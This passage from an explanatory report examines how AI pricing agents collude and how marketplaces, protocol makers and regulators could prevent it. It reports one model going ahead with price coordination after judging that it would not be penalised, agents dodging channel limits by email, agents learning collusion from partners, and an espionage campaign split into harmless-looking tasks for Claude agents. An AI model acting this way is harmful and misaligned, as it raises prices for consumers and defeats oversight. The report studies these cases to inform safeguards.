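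But the agent that starts the collusion does not necessarily gain from it. Fable 5 finished last in the Arena. In Lee's markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini kept the price up, while DeepSeek charged about six cents less and earned more. Gemini's owner would have reason to ask for a better model, but DeepSeek's owner would not, even though DeepSeek's customers also paid more than they would have without Gemini.

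Open-weight models, whose numerical parameters anyone can download, are a harder problem. Anderson points out that they rely on refusals as a safeguard and remain highly vulnerable. A seller could retrain one so that it no longer refuses to fix prices. The retraining would at least leave evidence of intent, which tacit collusion usually lacks. But a seller could instead choose an unaltered model that happens to set high prices.

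Even well-behaved agents can produce bad results as a group. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used Claude to divide an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks for other Claude agents. Pricing could be divided similarly, with one agent collecting rivals' prices, another recommending a match and a third updating the website. A sensible developer would not forbid any of these tasks. Anthropic concludes that good coordination does not follow naturally from the alignment of individual agents, and calls for work on the environments where agents interact.

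Tacit collusion is hard to train away for the same reason. A developer can teach a model to reject an email proposing a price floor, but matching a competitor's posted price is normal business. A model taught always to undercut competitors could lose money as the Llama sellers did. The developer would have to teach it to recognize when a price is too high for a particular market, which requires information about costs and demand that developers seldom have.

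### Using both

Training is better suited to preventing explicit deals, especially where no marketplace operator is watching. Interaction rules are better suited to stopping sellers from following each other's prices without a deal, and they also apply to agents whose developers or owners have done nothing to prevent collusion.

Each approach can also make the other more effective. Andon Labs found that when Opus 4.8 declined to collude, it seemed to do so to avoid the consequences, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had cited ethics. In one run, Opus 4.8 noticed a tool for reporting unfair behavior, considered whether another agent might report it, and went ahead with price coordination because the simulation did not list it as a violation. An explicit rule might have changed that decision. A written ban alone did little in the experiment where two firms divided a market, but a model that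 weighs consequences should respond to a penalty it expects to incur.

Training can in turn make a rule easier to enforce. If agents are trained not to look for hidden channels, an operator that closes the official channel has fewer hidden ones to search for. The operator still has to watch prices, because neither a closed channel nor an honest agent prevents sellers from settling at 1.91 in a market where the competitive price is 1.33.

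## Who could set and enforce interaction rules for AI agents

An operator can watch prices or close a channel only in a setting it controls. Several kinds of organizations control settings where AI agents interact, and some of these organizations earn more when the agents collude.

| Who controls the setting | Rules it can impose now | Incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Marketplaces | When sellers may reprice, what data they receive, how offers rank, fines and bans | Depends on how the marketplace charges sellers |
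| Exchanges | Clearing, tick sizes, delays on orders | Favors high trading volume |
| Companies running teams of agents | Channels, memory, division of work, who checks whom | Strong if bad work hurts the company, weak if it hurts others |
| Makers of agent protocols | Message formats, proof of identity, record-keeping | Favors wide adoption, and perhaps control over access |
| Regulators | Rules for every venue in a jurisdiction, if the law allows them | Public duty, with limited information about costs and demand |

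### What a marketplace earns from high prices

A marketplace could adopt most of the rules that researchers have tried on simulated sellers without a new law, but it may not want lower prices. Calvano's two-seller market gives a rough idea of how much that depends on the fee the marketplace charges. The table shows the marketplace's income from every 100 shoppers with a flat fee of 15 cents a sale and with a 10% commission, ignoring any effect of the fee on sellers' prices.

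| Price | Sales | Income from flat fee | Income from commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.47 (competitive) | 94 | $14.14 | $13.89 |
| $1.73 | 85 | $12.82 | $14.79 |
| $1.93 (monopoly) | 73 | $10.95 | $14.05 |

A marketplace that charges a commission earns the most when sellers' prices are about $1.73, where their collusion index is 0.78. It would therefore have reason to stop extreme collusion but tolerate moderate collusion. Its gain over competition is small, though, and would disappear if high prices drove about 6% of its shoppers to a cheaper site.

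### Companies and protocol makers

A company that runs its own team of agents has the most control, because it can change both the agents and the setting they interact in. It also has good reason to stop an agent from approving unchecked code, since it would have to deal with any faults. It has much less reason to stop its pricing agent from matching a rival's price increases. Idowu and colleagues suggest that the people who tune agents for performance should not also set the thresholds for detecting collusion. That separation would help most where the company profits from collusion.

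Protocols are shared technical standards that let agents work with other software. The Autorité de la concurrence's *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026), an opinion on AI agents by France's competition authority, describes several. MCP connects agents to outside data and applications, and A2A standardizes messages between agents. Google and OpenAI are testing shopping protocols called UCP and ACP.

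The maker of a shopping protocol could allow only a fixed set of messages, such as an offer, an acceptance or a fault report, and no free text. In Cooper and Kühn's experiment, a limited set of messages kept players from making credible threats. But a protocol maker cannot decide when a shop changes its prices, and agents that also have email can use it to bypass the restriction.

Most companies that responded to the Autorité de la concurrence worried that a dominant company would gain control of a protocol and dictate terms to everyone who needs it. The authority therefore recommends open standards, developed transparently and collaboratively. An open standard can still restrict what agents say to each other, but only if its developers choose to include that restriction, and so far the discussion has been about keeping access open.

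### What competition authorities have said

Regulators can impose rules that a marketplace would not choose. Legislators in Western Australia and Germany gave authorities power over when petrol prices can change. Without such a law, authorities usually have to bring a case, and the result binds only the companies involved, as with the airline decree and the RealPage settlement.

Competition authorities writing about AI agents have so far focused almost entirely on conduct and liability rules, which prohibit certain behavior and decide who is responsible for it. They have written little about market design rules, which change a market's timing, information or clearing for everyone, whether or not anyone has misbehaved.

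The French opinion treats collusion as a future risk. Respondents told the Autorité de la concurrence that it would arise only if agents set prices for sellers and negotiated for buyers. Tacit coordination could then follow if sellers relied on only a few different agents. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84% of the world market for AI agents in May 2026. But the authority concluded that agents could still do too little to collude, because they could not yet negotiate or truly represent a buyer. Shopping services in which an agent completes the purchase were not yet available in France.

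That conclusion is less reassuring for sellers' pricing software, which does not need to negotiate to keep prices high. German petrol stations' margins rose when competing stations adopted such software, and in experiments, language models acting as sellers have kept prices high just by observing each other.

The Autorité de la concurrence makes six recommendations in its opinion. It wants governments to apply existing law fully, to try guidelines and consultation before new legislation, and to legislate at EU level if they must. It also asks for vigilance about how agents rank and recommend services, and for users to be able to switch agents easily. None of these would set the timing of price changes, limit what sellers see of each other or alter how a market clears.

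The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gives businesses more specific advice in *AI and collusion* (2026). It tells them not to let rivals' confidential information influence their prices, even through a supplier's software, and to take care when using the same algorithm as a competitor. It advises those that use language models to consider stress-testing their prompts and adding explicit instructions not to collude. Such instructions are an agent-side measure, and a written ban had no reliable effect when two simulated firms could divide a market.

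The penalties are more substantial. A business can be fined up to 10% of its annual turnover, and an informant can receive up to £250,000. The CMA has also extended leniency (reduced penalties for companies that confess) to exchanges of sensitive information through a shared algorithm. In March 2026 it began investigating Hilton, IHG and Marriott on suspicion of sharing such information, according to TLT's *CMA focus on AI and competition law*. The investigation also covers CoStar, which runs the data tool the hotels used, so it reaches a company that controls part of the setting.

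The UK's CMA says it may be able to use a market investigation to remedy coordination without showing that the businesses reached any tacit or explicit understanding. The remedy could in principle be a market-design rule that limits what data sellers receive or when they reprice. Greenberg Traurig's *AI and Consumer Markets* reports that UK regulators are assessing whether market investigations, and newer conduct requirements for powerful digital companies, could apply to AI agents.

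On October 30, the CMA and the UK's financial, data-protection and communications regulators issued a joint statement on agents that act for individual people. According to the DRCF's announcement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), the statement explains how existing law applies to these agents and how the four regulators will work together. The announcement does not introduce new rules.

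Singapore's competition authority, the CCS, published its first market study of AI in November. Xinhua's *Singapore watchdog flags AI risks to competition, consumers* (2026) reports the authority's warnings that AI systems could learn to coordinate prices and that dominant providers could stop rival agents from working with other operating systems. The authority's main tools are again liability and advice. According to Jones Day's *AI and Antitrust in Singapore* (2026), its position is that a business cannot escape responsibility by buying its pricing software from someone else. The CCS (2026) also offers companies a toolkit for checking their own compliance.

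Liability works best when an investigator can find evidence of wrongdoing. Alvin Koh, the authority's chief executive, told MLex that with algorithms there would be no "smoking gun between human actors". Market-design rules would be most useful in this situation, but none of the three countries' authorities appears to have proposed one for AI agents.

### Freezing one seller's price

*Limiting Algorithmic Coordination* (Gal, 2023) describes a remedy called a mandatory time lag. When a regulator detects high prices that probably result from coordination, it picks one seller and forbids it to change its price for a set period. The other sellers can then undercut that seller, which cannot respond until the period ends.

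The threat of a freeze is also supposed to lower prices. Suppose the regulator picks one of five colluding sellers at random, and a freeze would cost that seller $1 million in lost sales. Each seller faces an expected loss of $200,000, so it would give up as much as that in profit to avoid the risk. Gal notes that the products must be similar and the other sellers must be able to serve the frozen seller's customers.

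A well-coordinated group might get around the freeze. Suppose the five sellers offer identical products and share the monopoly profit equally. While one is frozen, the other four could all charge one cent less and split its customers. Over many random freezes, each seller would earn nothing a fifth of the time and a quarter of the profit otherwise, which averages to one-fifth, as before. The four would have to agree on the one-cent cut without starting a price war, but that may not be hard for sellers that are already colluding. Gal acknowledges that algorithms may find it profitable not to undercut each other, and describes the freeze as a thought exercise rather than a call for action.

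Gal also discusses a version by Sagi, in which a large price cut by one seller freezes its rivals at their old, higher prices. This protects the price cutter from retaliation, much as dynamic price-directed prominence does. The freeze could also drive less efficient sellers out of business, and the regulator would have to make sure that the frozen sellers did not change their quality or terms instead. Siciliani's version is simpler and needs only a marketplace, which would let sellers change their prices only at set intervals, such as twice a day. If all sellers could only change prices at the same times, the marketplace would recreate the simultaneous pricing that helped Perth's petrol retailers.

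Gal is more confident about paying one seller to charge low prices for a while. Garra's random seller had a similar effect in simulation. Gal would instead pay an existing supplier, which already has stock and delivery, and might auction the subsidy to find out how large it must be. Each supplier would have reason to accept, because it would lose customers and get no subsidy if a rival accepted instead. The chosen supplier would need enough capacity to threaten the others' sales.

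### Broader research agendas

Idowu and colleagues sort human defenses against collusion into sanctions, leniency and whistleblowing, monitoring, market design, and governance, and suggest an equivalent of each for AI. A platform could give agents different, partly overlapping information, rotate the names they see for each other, or keep shuffling agents between groups. It could limit an offending agent to low-value transactions before suspending or banning it.

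The paper is conceptual and does not test these ideas. Some of them also conflict with each other or with enforcement, since limiting communication could prevent agents from reporting collusion, and changing names would make it hard to keep a record of offenses. A platform could still keep that record by hiding agents' identities from each other but not from itself, as the FCC did with bidders. Shuffling agents seems less likely to work, because new agents in the code-checking experiment often learned to collude from the partner they joined.

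The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control*, a call for research proposals, comes closest to a program for testing interaction rules. The foundation wants to fund work on what information to reveal to which agents. It also wants to fund ways to stabilize volatile networks, such as stopping activity in an emergency, preventing agents from synchronizing their actions, or limiting how often they act. The methods should still work when agents have different owners and an overseer sees only part of what happens.

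Limiting how often agents can act would have helped with the job queue that Anthropic's agents flooded, but in Sannikov and Skrzypacz's model, a slower pace can make collusion possible. A trial of such a limit should therefore measure prices as well as stability.

### Moving to another venue

A seller that dislikes a marketplace's rules can leave. If the rules reduce its profit from $10 to $6 a sale, and a site without them would still allow $10, the seller gains by moving only if it keeps more than 60% of its sales. Shoppers have little reason to follow it to higher prices, so a large marketplace can probably enforce rules that would drive most sellers away from a small one.

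Moving a conversation is much easier. Sellers' agents could keep trading in the marketplace while discussing prices by email. A ban on messages is therefore easier to escape than a rule on ranking or repricing, which applies wherever the agents talk.

Idowu and colleagues warn that countries and platforms with lighter rules may attract more activity, and that others may then weaken theirs to compete. EU-wide legislation, the French preference, would reduce this problem within Europe but would take longer than changing one marketplace's terms.

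### Copies and new names

Escalating penalties require the enforcer to know who has offended before. An owner can copy an agent, alter it slightly and register it as new at almost no cost. In the experiment with an enforced rulebook, a firm that could register again after every warning would never have paid a fine.

The obvious remedy is to keep the record on the business that owns the agent and collect the fine from that business. The authorities' insistence on liability helps because it already makes the owner responsible. Limits on action rates should also apply to each owner as a whole. Otherwise, an owner whose agent is limited to one price change a minute could run 60 copies and make one change a second.

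A marketplace would still have to know which agents share an owner. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which the Autorité de la concurrence mentions, distinguishes legitimate shopping agents from malicious bots, but two legitimate agents can belong to the same company. Requiring a deposit for each registration could discourage owners from registering under new names to avoid fines, provided the deposit was larger than the fine avoided. It would also burden small newcomers, which a marketplace trying to prevent collusion should want to attract.

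### Telling useful cooperation from harmful

Agents that act alike may be colluding, or they may have had the same training or faced the same rise in costs. Idowu and colleagues add that for new uses of AI, nobody may know what competitive behavior looks like. An enforcer using a strict detector would punish innocent agents and might make others too cautious to cooperate on legitimate work.

An operator can avoid part of this problem by deciding in advance which agents may talk to each other and about what. Rules that apply to everyone, such as requiring sealed offers, also spare the operator from judging each act. But these rules burden honest participants, so the operator needs some evidence that a rule is worth having.

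When an operator can repeat agents' runs, Idowu and colleagues suggest replaying an episode with the communication altered or partly removed. If two sellers' prices fall when they can no longer exchange messages, the channel was probably helping them collude. If prices stay high, the result is less informative, because the sellers may still be following each other's public prices.
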